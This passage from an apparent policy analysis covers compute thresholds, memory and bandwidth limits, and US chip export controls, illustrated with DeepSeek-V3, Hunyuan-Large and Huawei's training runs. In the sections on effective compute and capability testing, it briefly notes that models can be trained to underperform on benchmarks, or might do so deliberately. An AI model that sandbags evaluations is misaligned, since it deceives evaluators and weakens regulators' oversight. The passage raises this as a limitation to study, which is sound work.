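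Errors in the estimates can be as large as the effect of recomputation. For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. For a reported 8 × 10^24, that range extends to 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines don't specify what happens when an estimate is below the threshold but the top of its range is above it, so such a developer would be wise to keep a detailed record of the calculation.

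### What else goes into the total

The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute, so pretraining compute alone may not determine whether a model reaches it. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly available, the forward passes that produced the data count too, including those for discarded samples. Suppose the developer in the example had used a dense model with 500 billion parameters to generate two trillion tokens and kept a tenth of them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the text would have taken 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 10^25 before any fine-tuning.

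Developers also need not count the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training, or to train a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that such methods can use a lot of compute and improve capabilities, but current rules often don't count them.

The EU has a separate test for people who modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May, a law firm, they normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, that threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The earlier example of fine-tuning on a single accelerator with offloading took 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, one 50,000th of the threshold. An accelerator sustaining 250 trillion FLOP/s would need more than 260 years to reach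 it. Memory-saving software therefore makes many more fine-tuning runs possible without pushing them over the threshold.

### Low-precision operations

A 4-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one under both the Commission's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum's method. SB 53 and Executive Order 14110 include both integer and floating-point operations and give no weights for precision. Switching the example run from 16 bits to 8 would leave its total at 8 × 10^24 operations under all four.

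Lower precision affects the hardware method because an H100's peak rate roughly doubles when it works in 8 bits. The peak rate in the formula has to match the format in which the developer measured utilization. Combining an 8-bit utilization figure with the 16-bit peak would halve the estimate for the example run, to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues advise using the matching peak for each phase of a run that changes format.

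The argument for counting operations equally at every precision is that precision makes only a marginal difference to models trained with the same number of operations. The evidence supports this for 8-bit training, but is weaker for 4-bit training, where a loss gap of about 1 percent could be worth more than half the compute. Equal counting may therefore overstate what a 4-bit run achieved, but it avoids the need to measure loss.

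Equal counting also becomes less clear for networks that use hardly any multiplication. Erben and colleagues suggest that the count for BitNet, which has one-bit weights and replaces multiplications with additions, could fall from 6*ND* to 0.16*ND*. They get this figure by dividing 6 by the ratio of energy used, so it measures energy, not operations. About half the operations in a matrix multiplication are additions, so removing every multiplication would only reduce the count to about 3*ND*. A developer who used the energy-based figure would report less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that would ordinarily take 10^26.

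### Thresholds on clusters

Executive Order 14110 also required reports on clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, counting machines in one data centre joined by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, pointed out at the time that the order didn't make clear which precision to use when measuring speed. Reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but only about 51,000 at 8-bit.

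Scher and colleagues propose a threshold about 6,300 times lower. Their agreement would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, and 16 of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s (16 × 989 trillion), calculated by adding up the chips' rated speeds. The definition also includes a networking speed of 25 gigabits per second.

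The agreement also states its limit in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The limit is 253,184, or 15,824 trillion operations per second × 16 bits. This avoids the earlier order's ambiguity about precision, because an H100 calculates about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so its total processing performance is nearly the same at both precisions.

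Both definitions describe speed, which memory doesn't affect. Suppose two clusters are each rated at 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, but one has 1,280 GB of accelerator memory and the other has 3,840 GB. Both fall on the same side of any speed threshold. But at 16 bytes per parameter, the first can hold the model state of a model with up to 80 billion parameters, and the second can hold that of a model with up to 240 billion.

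The extra memory helps little in pretraining a model from scratch on one such cluster. At 40 percent utilization, either cluster would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. Under the scaling law from the previous section, the best model for that budget has about 41 billion parameters. Its model state takes about 660 GB, which fits in either cluster's memory. Either cluster would need about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

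The second cluster could fine-tune the 240-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in a little over six hours, but the first couldn't hold that model's state in its accelerators without a more compact format or offloading. A speed threshold can therefore be a reasonable guide to what a cluster can pretrain by itself but a poor guide to which existing models its owner can fine-tune.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes amending the agreement by Scher and colleagues. It recommends registration thresholds for clusters based on computing speed, accelerator memory or both. The memory limit matching the agreement's speed limit would be 1,280 GB, the total memory of 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

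### What a memory threshold has to specify

The model size that a limit in gigabytes corresponds to depends on the software. The following figures use the byte counts from earlier sections and exclude memory for activations and workspace.

| Training method | Bytes per parameter | Largest model state that fits in 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training with Adam | 16 | 80 billion parameters |
| The same without a master copy | 12 | 107 billion |
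| All values in 16 bits, no master copy | 8 | 160 billion |
| LoRA fine-tuning, frozen 16-bit weights | about 2.06 | about 620 billion |

The drafters first have to decide which kind of training the limit is meant for. A limit chosen for 16-bit pretraining allows fine-tuning of a model almost eight times as large.

Drafters also have to decide whether host memory counts. A limit on accelerator memory alone would leave out the 86 percent that OOM kept elsewhere in its largest test. But they can't simply count host memory toward the same limit. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each might have 4 TB of host memory between them, so a cluster that exactly met the 1,280 GB limit would have more than 5 TB in total. A combined limit would have to be about four times as high to treat that cluster the same way. It would also need to apply only to machines with accelerators, because many database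 servers have terabytes of memory and are of little use for training.

Host memory is also harder to inspect than HBM. An inspector can work out total HBM from the number and type of chips, but owners can add or remove host memory at any time. A rule could count the maximum host memory a server supports instead of the amount installed, but it would then cover many servers that have far less than the maximum.

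If the rule counts memory outside the accelerator, it needs a minimum bandwidth, measured by how fast data reaches the accelerator. Otherwise disks would count too. The table below applies several possible minimums to the systems described earlier. To avoid waiting for data, an accelerator sustaining 250 trillion FLOP/s must process a certain number of tokens each time it loads a layer's weights at the minimum bandwidth. The last column gives that number.

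| Minimum speed to the accelerator | Memory that counts | Tokens per load |
|---|---|---|
| None | HBM, host memory and disks | No fixed number |
| 20 GB/s | HBM and host memory | 12,500 |
| 100 GB/s | HBM and a GH200's host memory, but not an H200 server's | 2,500 |
| 1,000 GB/s | HBM only | 250 |

A minimum of 20 GB/s fits the evidence on offloading best. An H200 has room for a batch of that size, and Yuan and colleagues ran a 120-billion-parameter model over a link that achieved about 26 GB/s. A minimum of 100 GB/s would exclude the host memory they used. The rule should refer to rated speeds because measured speeds vary with the software. The drafters would have to allow for the difference.

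The limit will also need revision as software improves. If training at 8 bytes per parameter became normal, a regulator would have to lower the limit from 1,280 GB to 640 GB to keep it equivalent to 80 billion parameters. So far, memory per parameter has fallen slowly, from the 16 bytes Rajbhandari and colleagues counted in 2019 to about 13 in the A.X K1 run described in 2026, or roughly 3 percent a year. By comparison, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Two training runs are weak evidence for a trend, and a single new number format could halve the bytes per parameter at once. Reviewing the limit whenever a large run shows that a smaller format trains equally well would therefore make more sense than lowering it by a fixed percentage each year.

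New chips create the opposite problem because they have more memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, but ten H200s, with 141 GB each, exceed that even though they calculate no faster than ten H100s. A fixed limit will therefore cover smaller clusters as memory per chip grows, and a regulator may face pressure to raise it at the same time that better software is a reason to lower it.

Existing rules leave revision to case-by-case decisions. The AI Act allows the EU to update its threshold but contains no formula for doing so (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's Department of Technology has to assess the state's law each year and, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, may advise the legislature on changing which developers the law covers. Scher and colleagues would let the parties to an agreement change its thresholds after it takes effect.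 A memory threshold could make such decisions simpler if the law fixed a model size and a technical body published the current number of bytes per parameter. The limit in gigabytes would be the product of the two, and only the number of bytes per parameter would need regular review.

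## Checking thresholds on chips

US export rules apply to a chip before anyone has trained a model on it. The exporter compares the chip's rated specifications with limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that licenses such exports. Most of the limits are on arithmetic performance, and the few on memory apply to how fast it delivers data, not how much it holds.

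### The specifications in the rules

The main specification is total processing performance (TPP), which the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues also uses. BIS's formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula for TPP, 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, includes the 2 to count the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets usually count both already, so an exporter can multiply the advertised FLOP/s, in trillions, by the bit length. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, is rated at 330.3 trillion FLOP/s in 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 5,285 (330.3 × 16). *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gets the same result but labels the 330.3 as MacTOPS. Using 330.3 as MacTOPS in the formula would give 10,570, twice the correct value.

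The current limits date from October 2023, when BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in the Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the upper of two controlled groups. The RTX 4090 meets that threshold, so exporting it to China requires a licence. Nvidia responded with the slightly slower RTX 4090D.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Limiting it stops manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under these rules, is rated at 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so its TPP is 2,368. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The lower controlled group begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips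 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is just below the TPP threshold in the first case and the density threshold in the second.

Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded an arithmetic limit and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia then made the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s instead of 900. The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, so the H800 needed a licence too.

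In December 2024, BIS (2024) added HBM itself to its export controls. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains that the new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A 110-square-millimetre stack of memory chips would reach that threshold at 220 GB/s, and each of the six stacks in an H200 delivers about 800 GB/s. The control did not restrict the H20's 96 GB, because it applies only to stacks sold separately and not to HBM already packaged with a processor. BIS aimed it at Chinese companies that build their own accelerators.

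### Memory limits added in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, BIS (2025) told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor belongs in the upper controlled group unless they could show otherwise. One way was to show that the chip had a low transistor count, and for later years the rule set a higher maximum for chips without HBM. This test considered whether a chip had HBM but set no limit on the memory's size or speed. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

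The government also restricted the H20 because of how fast it moves data. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or the combination. The government informed Nvidia of the requirement directly, and BIS published no numerical limit. The government issued licences that August.

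BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set a published limit on a processor's memory bandwidth in January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for controlled chips going to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X is closer to the limits, at 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

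Applicants must also report how much memory is packaged with the chip, and an independent American laboratory has to confirm the figure. But the rule sets no maximum amount of memory, so a version of the H200 with twice the memory at the same bandwidth would get the same review.

The definition of total DRAM bandwidth includes HBM and graphics memory. It excludes memory that a chip reaches over an external link, provided the exporter counts that link as interconnect bandwidth, which the rule also doesn't limit. The 6,500 GB/s threshold therefore doesn't cover the host memory that MegaTrain uses on an ordinary server. It probably doesn't cover a new kind of external memory box either. Tom's Hardware's *Penguin shows off photonic memory box at SC26* (2026) describes one with 576 GB of HBM that sends data over optical links at about 3,600 GB/s in each direction. This gap is small for now, because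 Nvidia's data-centre GPUs lack the interface the box needs and customers won't get samples until the second half of 2027.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in another listed country, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced. The published rules appear to leave these limits in place in December 2026:

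| What BIS measures | Limit | Consequence for China |
|---|---|---|
| TPP and performance density, upper group | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Licence needed |
| TPP and performance density, lower group | TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Licence needed |
| Bandwidth density of separate HBM stacks | 2 GB/s per mm² | Licence needed, with an exception for some exporters below 3.3 |
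| TPP and total DRAM bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review if the chip is below both |
| Aggregate TPP available remotely | 12 million | Licence needed above this |
| Interconnect bandwidth | None | Applicants report it |
| Memory capacity | None | Applicants report it |

The 3.3 in the third row comes from BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, in a version dated February 2025.

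Like other speed limits, the remote-access limit allows very different amounts of memory. Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s with 61 terabytes of HBM in total, 758 H200s with 107 terabytes, or 577 MI325Xs with 148 terabytes. As with the smaller clusters in the previous section, the difference hardly matters for pretraining, because the best dense model that 758 H100s could train in a year has only about 5 terabytes of model state.

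### What software can make up for

Memory-saving software, especially offloading and sharding, is best at replacing memory capacity, which BIS doesn't limit.

Software can also partly compensate for a slow interconnect. Recomputation or lower precision frees memory, which may let a developer divide the model in a way that needs less communication between chips. Full sharding, however, adds to that communication.

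A low TPP is much harder to overcome, because most of these techniques don't make a chip calculate faster. Lower precision does, at some risk to quality. An H20 can calculate twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, although its TPP is 2,368 in both cases. But an H100 also doubles its speed, so the ratio of their speeds doesn't change.

Software can't change a chip's performance density, which is a property of the silicon. It can partly make up for limited memory bandwidth. FlashAttention and large batches reduce the need for bandwidth in training, but this works less well when a finished model generates text. Software can also reduce the HBM that each run needs, but it can't produce more HBM stacks for a company that wants to build accelerators.

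### Hunyuan-Large and the H20

Gupta and colleagues argue that Chinese developers had already overcome the limits on arithmetic with better software. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active. They write that Tencent explicitly says in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s.

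A copy of that documentation from the same month, archived by Ecosyste.ms, supports the narrower claim that Tencent had tested fine-tuning of the finished model on H20s. According to its fine-tuning instructions, with ZeRO stage 3 and offloading, full fine-tuning needed at least 32 GPUs and LoRA at least 8. Neither the instructions nor the model card, Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*, identifies the chips used for pretraining.

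Gupta and colleagues checked the released code for features that only some chips support. The code uses a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD. It also uses the bfloat16 number format, which Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and direct transfers between GPUs, which Nvidia allows only on data-centre models. Those two features rule out older chips and gaming cards. But they acknowledge that the code can't be used to tell an H20 from an A100 or H100. Tencent may well have pretrained the model on H20s, but the public evidence shows only that the model can be fine-tuned on them.

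For fine-tuning, we can estimate how much came from software and how much from the H20's larger memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model state takes 6,224 GB.

| Setup | Minimum number of chips |
|---|---|
| 80 GB chips, model state sharded | 78 |
| 96 GB H20s, model state sharded | 65 |
| 96 GB H20s, sharded and partly offloaded (Tencent's figure) | 32 |

The first two rows leave no room for activations. The extra 16 GB per chip, which the rules didn't restrict, lowers the minimum by 13 chips, and offloading lowers it by another 33. All three setups also depend on sharding. With LoRA, the frozen weights alone take 778 GB at 16 bits, more than the 768 GB on eight H20s, so even that setup needs offloading.

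It was also slow. Tencent reports about 35 seconds per step for LoRA on eight H20s, with each chip processing one text of at most 2,048 tokens. That is 468 tokens per second at best. At four operations per active parameter per token, the chips did useful arithmetic at about 8 percent of their rated speed. Tuning on 100 million tokens would still be practical, taking two and a half days at that rate.

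Pretraining, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic speed. The H20's rated speed is only 15 percent of the H100's, although the paper describes it as offering three-quarters of the H100's performance. Pretraining Hunyuan-Large on about 7 trillion tokens required roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, finishing in three months would take about 4,700 H20s or 710 H100s. The H20s would have some 450 terabytes of HBM for 6 terabytes of model state, so neither their extra memory nor memory-saving software would have been decisive. Tencent would have needed more chips and electricity than with H100s, but a limit on each chip's TPP doesn't restrict how many chips a company can buy.

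The methods that Gupta and colleagues describe (bfloat16, sharding and mixture-of-experts) were also standard among American developers by 2024. They increase what an H20 can do, which matters if the aim is to keep China below a certain level of capability. If the aim is instead to stay ahead of China, these methods don't close the gap, because both sides use them.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek-V3 is a better test of software because its developers described the training in detail and adapted it to a restricted chip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The H800 had the same 80 GB of memory and arithmetic speed as the H100, and differed only in having a slower link to neighbouring chips.

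That link matters most for tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the work of each layer. The chips must combine their results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and the next operation usually has to wait for the combined result. If eight chips had split every layer of DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, each chip would have had to send about 25 GB for one text of 4,096 tokens. At the link's rated speed, this would take 0.125 seconds on H800s and 0.056 seconds on H100s. The arithmetic for the same text would take about 0.33 seconds if each chip sustained 346 trillion FLOP/s. If none of the communication overlapped with the arithmetic, it would lengthen the work by 38 percent on H800s and 17 percent on H100s.

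DeepSeek avoided this by not splitting the layers. It put different layers on different groups of chips, and different experts on different chips within each group. This arrangement needs a lot of activation memory because many microbatches are in progress at once. By the standard count of 34 bytes, a transformer of this size would need about 65 GB per chip for activations with DeepSeek's schedule. That is only a rough guide, since DeepSeek-V3's layers aren't standard, but it suggests why 80 GB would have been tight.

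The report lists several savings that made room:

- The software recomputed the normalisation steps and one set of attention matrices instead of storing their outputs.
- It stored many activations in 8 bits and Adam's two averages in 16.
- It kept a running average of the weights, used to check progress, in host memory.
- The main model and an added module that predicts a further token shared one copy of their input and output layers.

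DeepSeek's developers write that these memory savings let them do without "costly" tensor parallelism. This left the links between neighbouring chips free to carry tokens to their experts. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, which left fewer for the model's arithmetic.

The run performed well. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, so 6*ND* implies a model FLOPs utilization of about 35 percent against the chip's 16-bit peak. Utilization was about 17 percent against the 8-bit peak, the stricter comparison for a run that did most of its multiplication in 8 bits.

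In this case, software made up for much of what the rule had taken away by using memory and arithmetic capacity that the rule had left at the H100's level. The same savings would have helped on H100s too, so the part that offset the restriction is closer to the difference between 38 and 17 percent than to the full 38. If the chip had also had less memory, DeepSeek would have had much less to use in making up for the slower link.

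### Training on Chinese accelerators

Huawei has described two large training runs on its own Ascend accelerators. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports training a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 accelerators, at a model FLOPs utilization above 50 percent. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 accelerators. Utilization in that run was 30.0 percent, up from 18.9 percent before the engineers improved the software.

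Memory savings contributed to that increase. The engineers recomputed some activations and moved others to host memory, so they didn't have to recompute all of them. They also reduced the time that chips spent waiting for one another. The overall figures don't separate the two effects. Both results come from the company that sells the accelerators.

Even so, 30 percent is not far below DeepSeek-V3's 35 percent, and the comparison would be more favorable to Huawei if DeepSeek's utilization were calculated against its chips' 8-bit peak. Chinese engineers can evidently make good use of domestic chips. But utilization doesn't measure each chip's peak speed or how many chips Huawei can make.

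### The case for limiting HBM

Supporters of the HBM controls can accept all of this and still expect them to work, because the controls limit how many accelerators China can build. BIS justified them by calling HBM stacks "an important part of the production process for making advanced computing ICs" (quoted in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The controls also cover many stacks made outside the United States. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, argued in September 2025 that HBM limited Huawei's production more than processors did.

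If a manufacturer has a million memory stacks and each accelerator needs eight, it can build 125,000 accelerators. Offloading might reduce the number needed for training to four, which would let the manufacturer build twice as many accelerators if it could also make twice as many processors. But each accelerator would have half the memory bandwidth, which would reduce performance most when running models.

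A model that generates text must reread its weights for every new token. Hardwareluxx's *LPDDR6 für KI-Beschleuniger* explains that bandwidth therefore largely determines how quickly the next token can appear. With 16-bit weights, a chip performs about one operation per byte for each user it serves. An H100 can perform 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle until it serves around 300 users at once. The H20 has 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth and far less arithmetic capacity, so it can perform only 37 operations per byte read.

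The H20's memory bandwidth makes it a much better chip for running models than you would expect from its TPP. Two H20s could read the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model 57 times per second, compared with 48 times for two H100s, so the H20s would be faster for a single user. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would double both rates. Software can therefore make a model cheaper to run, but bandwidth still limits a given chip, which is a good reason for the government to have paid attention to it in 2025.

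The gap between processor performance and memory bandwidth is still growing, according to Chen's *Breaking AI's memory wall* (2026), so the bottleneck is likely to last. But there are alternatives to HBM. Hardwareluxx describes a design from the chip-design company Cadence that connects an accelerator to 576 GB of LPDDR6, a type of memory developed for phones and laptops, at 3,100 GB/s, close to the H100's 3,350. The bandwidth is theoretical, and the design, which is an example rather than a finished product, needs 36 separate memory interfaces. Because LPDDR6 isn't HBM, 3A090.c doesn't cover it. BIS's limit on total DRAM bandwidth does count such memory, but it applies only to export reviews of American chips, so it doesn't affect an accelerator that a Chinese company builds with Chinese memory.

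## Choosing what a rule should measure

Governments can keep measuring operations and chip speeds, switch to effective compute, add limits on memory and bandwidth, or regulate models by what they can do in tests. An ideal measure would be known before training starts, easy for an outsider to check, hard to game, stable over time and closely related to risk. No measure does well on all five, so the best choice depends on what the rule is for.

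### Counting operations and hardware

Supporters of compute thresholds treat training compute as an indirect measure of risk. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy". More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but there are exceptions at every step.

They therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the results would determine which safeguards the models need. Other laws work similarly. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

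A first filter has to be easy to apply and work early. Developers plan the size of a model and its training data before a run starts, so they can estimate in advance the number of operations training will take. This number is also fairly hard to game, because a developer who uses the same methods with fewer operations usually gets a weaker model.

A compute threshold also spares small developers, because the operation count rises with cost. At 40 percent utilization and $1.80 per hour for an H100, the price Heim and Koessler assume, 10^25 FLOP costs about $13 million and 10^26 FLOP about $126 million. (Their own figures are $7 million and $70 million, which would require about 72 percent utilization at 16-bit precision.)

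Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to base thresholds on. One reason is that a model can become more capable after training if it does more computation for each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. The numbers are illustrative, but existing thresholds do not count the operations that a finished model performs for its users.

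Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the role of thresholds in existing rules. The EU lets a developer show that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, so false alarms can be corrected. Their reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the threshold doesn't lead anyone to test them. Heim and Koessler leave such models partly to other laws. Sastry and colleagues also expect small specialised systems, such as military ones, to need a different approach.

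Better training methods make this problem worse over time. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 3.7 × 10^23 after three to cover the same capabilities. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should fall no faster than this, because society may become better at managing the risks. They also see a reason to raise it, since cheaper training means the threshold covers more small companies and universities.

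Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The RTX 3090 in Yuan and colleagues' tests sustained up to 35 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If new methods made training three times as efficient each year, it would take about eight years before a year of training on this GPU could produce a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. With a 60-fold gain each year, the top of the range Barnett cites, it would take just over two years. Both estimates assume that small runs gain as much from new methods as large ones, which Gundlach and colleagues' results make doubtful.

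### Counting effective compute

Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but one uses methods three times as efficient as the reference method. Both models have the same operation count, but the more efficient developer's model has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an effective-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover it. Regulators also wouldn't have to lower the threshold whenever methods improved.

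AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their own models. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to track fine-tuning. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 commentary, the company then loosened this to a "routine" check of whether, since the last full assessment, effective compute had grown fourfold or six months had passed.

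Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both triggers. The company measured the fourfold increase with automated tests in areas relevant to risk. It counted improvements from fine-tuning in months because it lacked a more precise way to estimate their effect.

In that version, effective compute affected only the timing of Anthropic's model tests, and a model's capabilities determined which safeguards it needed. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also depend on capabilities or on how people use a model. A footnote in that policy uses a related idea to explain the speed of AI progress, counting a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency as a ninefold "effective scaleup". Heim and Koessler also cite early safety policies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of policies that use effective compute.

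Effective compute would be much harder for a regulator to use than it is for a developer. Checking it may require details of training methods that companies keep secret. Its value also depends on the performance test used. If the test is loss, effective compute tracks risk no more closely than training compute does. If the test is a benchmark, a developer can lower the result by making the model do badly on purpose.

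The estimates are also so uncertain that a developer and a regulator could each make a reasonable one and still disagree about whether a model is above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler think further research might solve some of these problems. They suggest that effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if there were an agreed set of benchmarks. Statistical offices have agreed on the conventions behind GDP, but AI researchers haven't yet done so for effective compute. Even a reliable measure of effective compute would miss most effects of memory-saving software, because saving memory raises effective compute only if memory was limiting the developer.

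### Adding memory and bandwidth

A memory limit like the one Rahman proposes for clusters would cover machines that can hold large models but are too slow to reach a speed threshold. Memory is also a physical quantity that inspectors can check.

A limit in gigabytes doesn't set a fixed limit on model size, because the size it allows depends on the software, and offloading can move most of the data out of the accelerators. Gupta and colleagues object more broadly to limits on chip specifications, which they compare to whack-a-mole. Manufacturers design chips just below each limit, and better software makes those chips more useful.

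A memory limit could also burden people who pose little risk. Gupta and colleagues note that university laboratories often choose GPUs by memory per dollar instead of speed. Seventeen older A100s with 80 GB each would exceed 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, but together they are only about as fast as five H100s.

Careful drafting can reduce these problems. Sastry and colleagues recommend that rules on computing hardware exclude small-scale use and that governments periodically review which technologies they control. Tying the limit to a published number of bytes per parameter would keep the limit current as software changes. These measures do not address offloading unless the rule also counts host memory.

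Heim and Koessler advise attaching lighter duties to cruder measures. By that standard, memory is a reasonable basis for requiring owners to register a cluster, but it would be a poor basis for banning one. If the limit for registration is slightly too low, the only harm is some paperwork for owners.

### Testing what models can do

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that regulators should start from the harm they want to prevent. They point out that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers with about one-fourteenth of an H200's computing power. A threshold meant for large language models wouldn't cover such systems, however dangerous they were.

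One proposed definition of AI weaponization doesn't mention compute. It covers deliberately using an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. It also covers systems that could immediately do these things or make it much easier for someone else to do them. The clause about advantage is broad enough to include some systems for logistics and intelligence analysis, so regulators would have to decide which of those are dangerous enough to test.

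Government testers would then measure dangerous capabilities directly. A cybersecurity test, for example, would measure how quickly and how often a model exploits weaknesses in sample software, rather than what it knows about hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would design the tests. Chip makers seeking an export licence for a new product would have to lend it to the testers. If the tests showed that mid-range GPUs were enough for a dangerous task, the Department of Commerce would update its chip limits.

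This option accounts for memory-saving software more directly than the other three. Each test specifies the hardware, so testers would notice if new software made a dangerous task possible on a cheaper machine.

But testers need a model to test, and a developer can hide one. Heim and Koessler add that proving a model lacks a capability is hard, because small changes to a prompt can change the result. Developers can also train models to do badly on a test, and some models might do badly deliberately. Barnett thinks governments would most likely have to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because nobody could verify that a developer had deleted every copy. A model that takes 10,000 GPUs to train can run on just a few.

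Gupta and Reddie accept some of these criticisms. They think developers may optimise for the benchmarks and that central testing could become a bottleneck. To reduce these risks, they want testers to be independent of AI companies and open about how the tests work.

Gupta and Reddie would use test results to set hardware limits, while Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to test. The two approaches are compatible but require different amounts of testing. Heim and Koessler's filter would select a small number of large models. Gupta and Reddie want evidence of safety from anyone who deploys or exports advanced capabilities, including makers of small specialised systems.

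Other rules depend on who develops a model or how it is used. California's revenue threshold is easy to check, but a small company can train a dangerous model. Rules on uses such as hiring or education can apply regardless of a model's compute, and Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should work that way. Ansari describes a proposal by Williams and colleagues for companies that modify other developers' models, which would begin with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers.

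### Who gains from memory savings

Better training methods let more people reach a given level of capability and let those with the most compute reach a higher one. In a 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown called these the access effect and the performance effect. If methods become three times as efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 3 × 10^24, and one with 10^26 can do what used to take 3 × 10^26. The larger developer still has 100 times as much effective compute.

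Memory savings mostly help developers with few chips train models that would otherwise not fit. Yang and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter model on four H100s, about six times the size those chips could have held without offloading. A developer with thousands of well-connected accelerators gains much less.

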